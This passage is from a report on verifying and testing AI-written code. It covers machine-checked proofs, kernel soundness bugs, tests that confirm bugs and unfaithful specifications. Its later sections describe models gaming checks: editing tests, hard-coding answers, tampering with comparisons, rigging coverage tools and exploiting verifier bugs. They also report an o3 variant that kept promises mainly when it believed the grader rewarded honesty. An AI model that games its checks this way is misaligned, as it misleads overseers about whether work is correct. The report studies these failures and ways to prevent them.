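3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test more than a negligible fraction of them.

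*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 harnesses and took a few weeks. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, though that work proved much more than the absence of crashes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of Claude's proofs at about 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) reports that a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. No team could review that much proof, but nobody has to, because a machine checks it.

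The attempt to prove the theorems also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A proof fails where the program can crash, which leads the agent to the faulty code. *Pre-QED* (2026) mentions bugs that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try because it mostly uses small inputs. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched the bugs, so some of the theorems are about repaired code, not the versions people had installed. Anthropic also published specifications that Claude had failed to prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes from a larger set.

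### What the 239 theorems leave out

Not crashing is a weak property, and Claude could prove that all three wrong sorters have it. But the theorems also rule out failed assertions, so if the harness called `checked_sort`, the same theorem would mean that the sorter is correct on every list that fits into 64 MB. A property-based test contains most of a specification, and only its generator needs to be removed.

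Each theorem also covers only what its harness does. *Pre-QED* objects that a harness uses the library in one particular way, so its theorem can hold while the library is still buggy. For example, if a harness opened a file, read it and closed it, the theorem would cover every possible file but not a program that reads from a file after closing it or opens two at once. The paper proposes harnesses that model all legal ways of calling a library, and offers them for 29 of the libraries as open challenges because the proofs are harder.

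The theorems also apply only to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a simplified Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates how much the library matters with string comparison, which takes 14 instructions in the library that Anthropic used. In glibc, which most Linux systems use, the version that runs on Leip's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. Leip and his colleagues nevertheless proved a security property of a complete glibc program on an x86 processor in about six weeks. Their theorem assumes the exact processor model of their test machine.

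Anthropic's researchers also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, and prove with Verus that it follows a formal description of Python. They then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through it and through CPython, the standard interpreter. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. The proof establishes only that the interpreter matches the description. The random tests complement it by checking whether the description matches Python, which is best done by running Python.

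### The trusted base

A proof shows that a program is correct, provided that certain other things are correct. Those things make up the trusted base, and they depend on what the theorem is about.

| The theorem is about | Example | Trusted, besides the specification and the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model of the program | Boris Cherny's formalization of an Anthropic toolkit | That the model matches the code |
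| The source code | The zlib version in Lean | The compiler and the runtime |
| The machine code | The 123 libraries, Signal, xv6 | The model of the processor and of the system around it |

In the example in the table's first row, Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a toolkit's code in Lean, which led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because the proofs are about the Lean version. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people now use "formally verified" for very different things, as the table shows.

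Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler, which is the main reason for the extra work. The specifications and processor model must still be trusted, and they can be long. In the Signal proofs they take up about 26,000 lines, which is a lot to review, though 250 times shorter than the proofs. Mistakes do occur in this trusted part. Researchers proving xv6 correct found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal model of RISC-V, on which the theorems depended.

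### Where testers found bugs in verified programs

The classic comparison between proof and testing comes from C compilers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a verified C compiler from 2005, among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011) spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a random C program generator that later exposed faults in Claude's compiler, and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

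Csmith also found bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, but they were in parts of the compiler that nobody had proved correct, such as the front end, which reads the source text. It found none in the verified optimization passes, where mature compilers have many of their bugs. This is strong evidence for verification, because the same tool had found bugs in all the other compilers tested, and the testers had good reason to look for one in a verified compiler.

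A blogger repeated the experiment in April 2026 with lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, and described it in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. Like Keefer's round-trip test, that theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. The blogger removed all the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with about 105 million executions in total.

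It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program. The file's header lists a data size of several exabytes, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory. The bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered.

The agent's other discovery was more serious because it affected every version of Lean 4. Compiled Lean programs run on top of a runtime written in C++. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n bytes of memory plus 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit processor, sums wrap around to zero at 2^64, so with n = 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, 24 + n comes out as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a whole file into them, overwriting the memory that followed. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled this out, since they all assume the runtime is correct.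 Trying to prove the compiled program correct, runtime included, would have exposed the overflow.

### A false theorem that Lean accepted

A bug in the runtime can make a correct theorem useless in practice. A soundness bug in the kernel is worse, because the kernel can then accept a false theorem.

The Collatz conjecture is a famous open problem about whole numbers. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it (Openwall, 2026).

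The disproof was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Any statement can be proved from `False`, so the same bug would allow a proof that the empty sorter sorts. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after his report.

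The second checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. Using two checkers is still a good precaution because an attacker needs a flaw in each, but Kumar's proof shows that this is possible. Only a week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes (2026) on that version, this bug was less dangerous because it didn't affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking proofs from dishonest authors.

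Kleppmann called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That is still about right for human authors who make honest mistakes, since both bugs required a malicious program inside the proof file, which nobody writes by accident. The estimate looks too optimistic for language models. De Moura commented that cases like the Collatz one would keep happening, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Repeated attempts at a proof are harmless if the checker is sound, but if it is unsound they amount to a search for the flaw. An agent trained on whether the kernel accepts its proofs gets the same reward for an exploit as for a real proof.

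As a practical defence, a team can forbid proof files from running their own programs, and can export the finished proof and check it in a separate process with several kernels. The Ethereum Foundation, which is having a system for checking computations verified in Lean, points out a gap that these measures don't close. Before the kernel checks a theorem, another part of Lean translates it from the notation that people read. A bug in that part can't make the kernel accept a false statement, but it could result in the kernel accepting a valid proof of a different statement from the one on the page.

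Kernel bugs are at least easy to recover from. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can recheck all the old proofs with it, and those that didn't rely on the bug still pass.

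## When the model also writes or changes the check

A proof checker can work correctly and still certify the wrong program, because it checks the code only against the theorem it receives. In most of the cases so far, people had settled the tests, contracts or theorems before the model began. Coding agents now often write these too, or can edit them while they work.

A check is evidence about a program only if errors in the check are independent of errors in the program. Suppose a model takes "sort this list" to mean that it should also remove repeated numbers. It writes a sorter that does this and tests it with `assert sorter([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`, which the sorter passes but a correct one would fail.

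Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of a model's programs are wrong. Its tests catch 80 percent of the wrong programs, but none of those whose mistake the tests share. If the tests never share the program's mistake, about 5 percent of the programs that pass are wrong. If they share it for half of the wrong programs, about 13 percent are wrong. If they always share it, 20 percent are wrong, the same as without testing. Adding more tests that contain the same mistake doesn't help.

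A model can undermine a check by misreading the task and building the same mistake into both the code and the tests. It can also write a formal specification that doesn't match the task. Or it can game the check by satisfying or altering it without doing the task.

### Tests that confirm the bug

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each problem in three collections of Python tasks. For each problem, they kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest reference tests. The model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the wrong code or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests from the new conversation caught 25 percent of the faults, compared with 14 percent for tests from the original conversation.

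Both figures are low partly because the researchers picked faults that are hard to detect, but that choice doesn't explain the gap between them as easily. Tests written with the code in view ran about as many lines of it as tests written from the description alone, and often used inputs that triggered the fault more frequently, so their expected answers were probably wrong. When a model could already see the code, adding the task description raised the detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to question its own first attempt, but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

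In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) counted the model-written tests that assert a bug, meaning they pass on the buggy code and fail on the repaired code. They used 318 Java methods with real bugs and 11 models from 2025. One method should return true when it compares the text "abc" with an editable text object that also holds "abc". The buggy version returned false, and the model wrote a test that expected false.

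| Material given to the model | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description the model wrote from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description the model wrote from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither the code nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most tests are neither bug-asserting nor bug-revealing, largely because buggy code behaves correctly on most inputs. But when the models could see the buggy code, they wrote at least one bug-asserting test for about 62 of the 318 methods, and at least one bug-revealing test for only 45. Because a bug-asserting test expects the buggy behavior, it fails once somebody repairs the method, which may lead an agent to undo the repair.

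The third row shows a countermeasure that takes little extra work. The model first describes what the method is meant to do, then writes tests from that description without seeing the code. This raised the number of methods with a bug-revealing test from 45 to 73. Showing the model the code along with the description removed nearly all of the benefit.

More capable models also write tests that assert buggy behavior. The models that wrote the largest share of bug-revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write the largest share of bug-asserting tests from buggy code. This may be because both depend on how well a model works out what the code it is given does.

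Models do not necessarily write worse tests than people. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 69 percent of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' general-purpose, human-written tests caught 17.2 percent. The comparison favours the model because it wrote its tests for use when a bug is being fixed, while the human tests were not aimed at those bugs. Still, the result suggests that a model can write good tests when it has the right information about what the code should do.

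### Valid specifications of something else

The tools that read a formal specification can confirm only that it is well formed, even though a specification looks more trustworthy than a unit test. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether specifications written by models also match real systems. It uses TLA+, a language in which engineers specify concurrent and distributed systems. A model receives the source code of a real system and must describe its behavior in TLA+. The benchmark records runs of the real system and splits them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. It then tests whether the description allows each step.

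The benchmark's team later reran it with newer models. According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+?*, the leading models scored near 100 percent on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on conformance to the real code and 41 percent on invariants, the properties that the system should always preserve.

The specifications typically failed by describing the textbook version of a protocol instead of the actual program. ZooKeeper coordinates groups of servers and holds elections among them, in which a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both votes, as many textbooks do, and so allowed vote counts that the real program can never produce. When the team asked Claude to specify the database etcd, the result closely followed the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol that etcd implements, so any theorem proved about that specification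 would apply to the paper's description of Raft rather than to etcd's code.

These averages are for models without an agent's tools, and the scores behind them range from 16 to 81 percent on invariants. The team found that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the source code, were already strong at this work. Its own agent, Specula, gets full scores for conformance and invariants, but the team developed it alongside the benchmark.

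The same problem arises in translating mathematics into Lean, where researchers can use a prover to measure it. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical arguments and made a false version of each. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false formal statement. If a prover can prove the translation, the translator has silently corrected the error.

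In their example, a correct step derives the number 45 from the assumption that 3^x = 5. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, correctly declared x to be a real number. When the researchers changed 45 to 51, Kimina declared x to be a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is never true, anything follows from it, and Lean accepts the false step as a theorem.

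Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised translators, and all four often corrected errors silently. The one that handled correct steps best also silently corrected errors the most on the harder problems. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did this much less. The researchers suspect the cause is the specialised models' training, which favours statements that turn out to be provable. Silent correction is dangerous in program verification, where the statements that matter most are the ones a faulty program makes false.

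### What happens when the compiler gives feedback

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two judge models accepted translations as faithful for 57.7 percent of the 227. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority confirmed 54 as mistranslations. At least 27 percent of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

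Some of the mistakes are very hard to see. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same but is false, because Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity.

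Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with and without each of its tools. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but raised the share that the judges accepted by only 27.2 points. Nearly half of the gain in compilation therefore came from statements that compiled but failed the judges' test of meaning. The error messages were local and precise, and the agent used them to fix the errors they described, but they did not show when a repair had changed the theorem. Similarly, a compiler reports no error when an agent silences a type error with `any`.

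Newer models do far better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled in 94.3 and 96.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83.3 percent from each. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections, they classified only four as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to errors by the judge. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the accepted statements. But *Paper2Lean* (2026) also reports high accuracy for research papers. Experts judged 473 of 494 translated items (95.7 percent) faithful, and all the projects compiled.

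A lower error rate makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of faithful statements and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the statements are unfaithful, 79 percent of its rejections are real errors. If 1 percent are unfaithful, only 8 percent of its rejections are real errors, and a person reading them will mostly see false alarms.

### Specifications for programs

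For programs, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had agents write preconditions and postconditions in Verus for 581 programming-contest problems. They ran each specification on four kinds of test case. Their illustration is a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list, with positions counted from 0 and −1 for "not found":

| Test case | A faithful specification | A mistake that this case reveals |
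|---|---|---|
| Valid input: `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` | accepts it | requiring each element to be larger than the last |
| Invalid input: `[3, 2, 3]` | rejects it | checking only the list's length |
| Right answer: −1 when searching for 24 | accepts it | allowing only positions in the list |
| Wrong answer: 3 when searching for 20 | rejects it | allowing any position that holds 20 |

Many of the wrong answers came from real contestants on Codeforces, a contest site where participants can attack each other's programs with difficult inputs. A successful attack produces a plausible wrong output.

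With a budget of $2.50 per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 percent. Codex could often solve the problems that it specified wrongly. The researchers had suitable programming runs for 187 of those problems, and Codex had solved 153 of them in Python. A developer who asks Codex for a formal contract to check its code may therefore get correct code and a wrong contract.

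When the model writes the code, the contract and the proof together, a loose contract also gives it an easier proof to write. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 attempts at such packages in *VerusEval*. In one package that Verus accepted, the function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The contract required the result to have the same length as the shortest list but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists `[1, 2]` and `[3]` it allows `[9]` as well as `[3]`.

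Concrete test cases rejected 23.6 percent of the packages that Verus had accepted. Only 42.3 percent passed all three of the study's checks on meaning: a search for contracts that are always true or never apply, the test cases, and a comparison with a reference contract. The 42.3 percent figure is probably too low, because the comparison flags any contract that Verus fails to prove equivalent to the reference, even if it is equivalent. Reviewers also marked 36 of 61 suspicious references as probably defective. After the researchers repaired one of them, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

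### How often models game the check

So far this report has assumed that the model is trying to do the task. A model may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task, as with the database that stored no data and the graphics kernels that computed nothing.

To measure this, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, so that no program can both pass them and follow the task description. In one version, a single test expects a wrong value, and in the other, two tests expect different results for the same input. The prompt instructs models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed, so every pass breaks the instructions.

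GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the contradictory tasks, and o3 passed 49 percent. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of those with one wrong value.

Some of these passes may be more innocent than Zhong and colleagues' word "cheating" suggests. In a real project, a test that conflicts with a vague issue report is sometimes the better guide to what the maintainers want, and many SWE-bench tests check for details that the description leaves out. This doesn't excuse passing the contradictory tests, which no ordinary function can satisfy. Models passed those by editing the tests, writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or interfering with the comparison. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited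 tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

The rates come from 2025 models working on impossible tasks, so they don't measure how often a model cheats on tasks it can do honestly. Evidence from ordinary use is anecdotal. Regehr has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the tool that measures test coverage and write specific test cases into a program's logic.

Stronger models also find more of the gaps in flawed tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models search for patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks but behave differently from the human fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4 percent of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8 percent. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, and these models were asked to look for loopholes. But both models faced the same tests, so a test suite may stop being adequate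 as agents improve.

### Training a model to please its grader

Training may make models more likely to use such loopholes. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the cause in what models believe about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. A model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task, as long as the grader rewards doing the task. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could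 finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They did this with two versions of o3, one saved early and the other late in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Its beliefs about harmless coding style, such as which quotation marks the grader prefers, also influenced it more as the run went on, on average across 14 coding tests. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

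The evidence comes from one training run, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and safety training may change the result in released models. It still weakens the argument that a long record of passing checks shows a model has good intentions. A model that does whatever its grader rewards builds the same record, and it behaves differently from a well-intentioned model only where the check is wrong.

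A proof does not protect against a weak specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model trained on a verifier's verdicts soon settled on short, repetitive answers. Some specifications were too weak, and the one for a problem about the area of a farm contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model could earn full reward without writing the intended algorithm, even though the verifier's verdicts were correct.

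### Keeping the check out of the model's reach

The most direct way to stop models from gaming the tests is to hide them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this reduced gaming to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but less well for models that could cheat without editing them.

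Instructions helped too, though unevenly. The SWE-bench rows in this table are for the contradictory tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, contest problems with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
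| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop is easy to add and reduced honest performance only slightly, but it reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Averaged over the models, repeated attempts with feedback raised the honest pass rate from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. Models assigned to read the transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where the changes are larger and harder to follow.

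A hidden test still needs protection, because the grader has to run the agent's code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes graders that treat this code as hostile. They rebuild the program from its source, run it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score, and stop all its processes before calculating the result.

During training, developers can withhold rewards for the easiest shortcuts. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true, a precondition that is never true, or any change to the program. Without these rules, an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that fails to verify, and the model learns to write empty ones.

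### Reviewing and testing the specification

Human review of specifications is the usual advice because people can read a theorem far more quickly than its proof, but reviewers sometimes disagree and miss errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76 to 91 percent of cases on a random sample of Lean statements, and reviewers graded the theorem about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The two models that reviewed some of the same statements with access to Lean found two errors that most of the human reviewers had missed. In one, the translation had dropped a condition that the theorem needs to be true.

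A model shouldn't be the only reviewer of a specification either. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a concrete test.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates part of the review. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In an experiment on rules from two Texas legal codes, an automatic measure found that rules that failed the test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed. A misreading that the model makes both times would still pass the test.

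Another approach is to combine checks for competing goals. Regehr had Codex write functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about a value, such as which of its bits must be zero. These functions must be sound, meaning they never claim a fact that can be false, and should be precise, meaning they claim as much as possible. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a function can be sound by claiming nothing or precise by claiming falsehoods. With tools that measured both, Codex wrote better functions than Regehr had seen in LLVM or in his own group's earlier work. The functions were rather long, but he had set no limit on length.

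The two clauses of the sorting specification work the same way. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* include a similar pair of requirements for a Lua interpreter. Some test programs must run to the end and others must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores every error fails.

Developers can also test a specification by breaking the code on purpose, as researchers do to score postconditions. If the verifier still accepts the broken program, the specification is too weak. Agarwal and colleagues used wrong inputs and outputs instead of broken programs, but their results suggest how much this kind of test can reveal. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 77 percent when they tested only whether specifications accepted valid cases, and 58 percent when they also tested whether the specifications rejected invalid ones.

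## Do local, checkable goals suit language models better?

The case for giving language models types, contracts and small tests, instead of a reference output to match, rests on four claims:

1. A model repairs a failure more easily when the check shows where it is.
2. Checking each part as the model writes it stops errors from multiplying.
3. If every part is correct, the whole program is correct.
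4. Local checks are harder to game than global ones.

These claims can fail separately. An agent might repair every located fault within minutes and still assemble the repaired parts into the wrong program.

### Error messages with more and less detail

The clearest experiment on feedback involves no programming. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver compared each answer with a formal version of the machine's safety requirements. When the solver rejected an answer, the model got up to five chances to correct it. The four versions of the experiment differed only in the feedback the model received.

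| Feedback after a rejected answer | Rejected answers repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 10.0% | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 59.4% | 80.0% |
| The requirements and a counterexample | 97.1% | 98.5% |

Counterexamples probably helped more in this experiment than they would in programming. Each one is a state of the machine that the requirements allow but that contradicts the model's answer. If the model answers that the alarm must sound and the pump must stop, and the counterexample has the alarm sounding while the pump runs, the model only has to drop the claim about the pump. An input that makes a program fail seldom reveals so much about the correction.

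Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to find faults in solutions to programming contests. Arbiter returns a verdict, a diagnosis in words, and a small program that generates an input on which the solution should fail. Two other models got different parts of this output and could revise their solutions up to eight times. These are their average best scores, out of 100, on the hardest problems:

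| Feedback | Qwen3.6 35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting solution, before any revision | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and input generator | 13.4 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 20.1 | 39.1 |
| All three parts of Arbiter's output | 19.3 | 38.3 |

The diagnosis helped more than the input generator, and giving the model both was not consistently better than giving it the diagnosis alone. One likely reason is that the generator came without the correct output, so the model still had to work that out. The diagnoses also often included part of the repair. Three competitive programmers examined 163 diagnoses that had correctly identified a bug and found that 82 percent located its cause and 54 percent suggested a fix.

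Feedback that points to an exact place in the code can still lead to the wrong repair. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 57.9 percent of faulty programs after seeing test results, but 49.2 percent after compiler feedback. In one example, the compiler feedback pointed out unused arguments, and the model's repair left the real error in place.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a worse case. A plagiarism detector crashed and printed a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress. Claude identified a complicated recursive function as the cause and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the program no longer produced output. The crash was actually caused by two files in the user's data whose names differed only in capitalization, which the Mac's file system treated as the same name. The original function was correct, and Claude's version failed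 the existing unit tests.

To find out how much location is worth, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, took the true location of each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified from the human fix. GPT-5-mini got one attempt per bug in each of 61 settings, including these:

| Given with the bug report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No source code | 18 |
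| The files that need changing | 281 |
| The same files, with the exact lines marked | 282 |
| The same files, with the functions and exact lines marked | 299 |
| As above, plus related files and functions that a model selected | 317 |

The jump from 18 to 281 mostly shows that a model can't repair code it hasn't been given. Once it had the right files, also giving it the exact lines fixed only one more bug out of 500, which could easily be chance. Marking ten extra lines on either side often made the results worse, while adding related files usually improved them. *RGFL* (2026) likewise reports 70 bugs that its system couldn't fix even when given the right functions and classes. In Ding's StruSpec experiment, removing the location from the feedback made no difference.

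Knowing what kind of mistake it made may help a model more than knowing which line the mistake is on. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForge*, sort Dafny's error messages into four kinds and use a separate prompt for each. If an invariant is missing, for example, the model adds only the invariant. With GPT-5.5, this system verified 91.6 percent of 178 programs, 14.1 percentage points more than the best method that only returned the error and asked for a fix. Some of the gain may come from other parts of the system, such as its separate step for drafting the specification. More detailed hints don't always help more. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tried five levels of hints for fixing compilation errors, none of which named a file, function or line. The middle level led to the most successful edits, which the paper attributes to the longest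 hints scattering the model's attention.

Many reported gains from feedback include the benefit of extra attempts. For example, in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4 percent on the first response to 79.7 percent after revisions with a verifier's feedback. *AlgoVeri* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by holding the number of attempts constant. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, repairing a proof with the verifier's messages worked no better than starting again. Google's Gemini, by contrast, nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of repair. A model seems to need to be fairly strong before a precise error message helps more than another try.

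Verifiers often report little more than that a proof failed, but a model can also learn to supply the missing detail itself. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a model to write a concrete counterexample before repairing a failed Verus proof. The model produced a valid proof on the first attempt for 61.6 percent of 471 problems, 5.7 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If stronger models do this routinely, they will depend less on detailed feedback from the verifier.

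### Fifty modules

Suppose a program has 50 modules and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, all 50 are right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

If each module also has a perfect check and the model gets up to three tries at it, the model fails all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Each module therefore ends up right with probability 0.999, and all 50 do with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent.

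Suppose instead that the check accepts every correct module but also one in five wrong ones, and that the model retries until the check accepts. A single try produces a correct, accepted module with probability 0.9 and a wrong, accepted one with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The check rejects the remaining 0.08, so an accepted module is correct with probability 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978.

| Procedure | One module right | All 50 right |
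|---|---|---|
| One try, no check | 0.900 | 0.5% |
| Perfect check, up to three tries | 0.999 | 95% |
| Check that accepts one wrong module in five, retry until accepted | 0.978 | 33% |

More retries can't improve on 33 percent, because the model never revisits a wrong module that the check has accepted. Getting back to 95 percent would require a check that accepts at most about one in every 108 wrong modules, and an ordinary set of unit tests is unlikely to be that good.

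Local checks also save a lot of work. With a perfect check on each module, the model writes about 56 modules on average to get 50 right ones. If the only check were a perfect test of the whole program, and the model started afresh after every failure, it would write 194 complete programs on average, or about 9,700 modules. Real agents keep most of their code and edit it, so the true difference is much smaller, and Carlini reduced it further by mixing the new compiler's files with GCC's. But the calculation shows why a bare "fail" on a large program leads to so much extra work.

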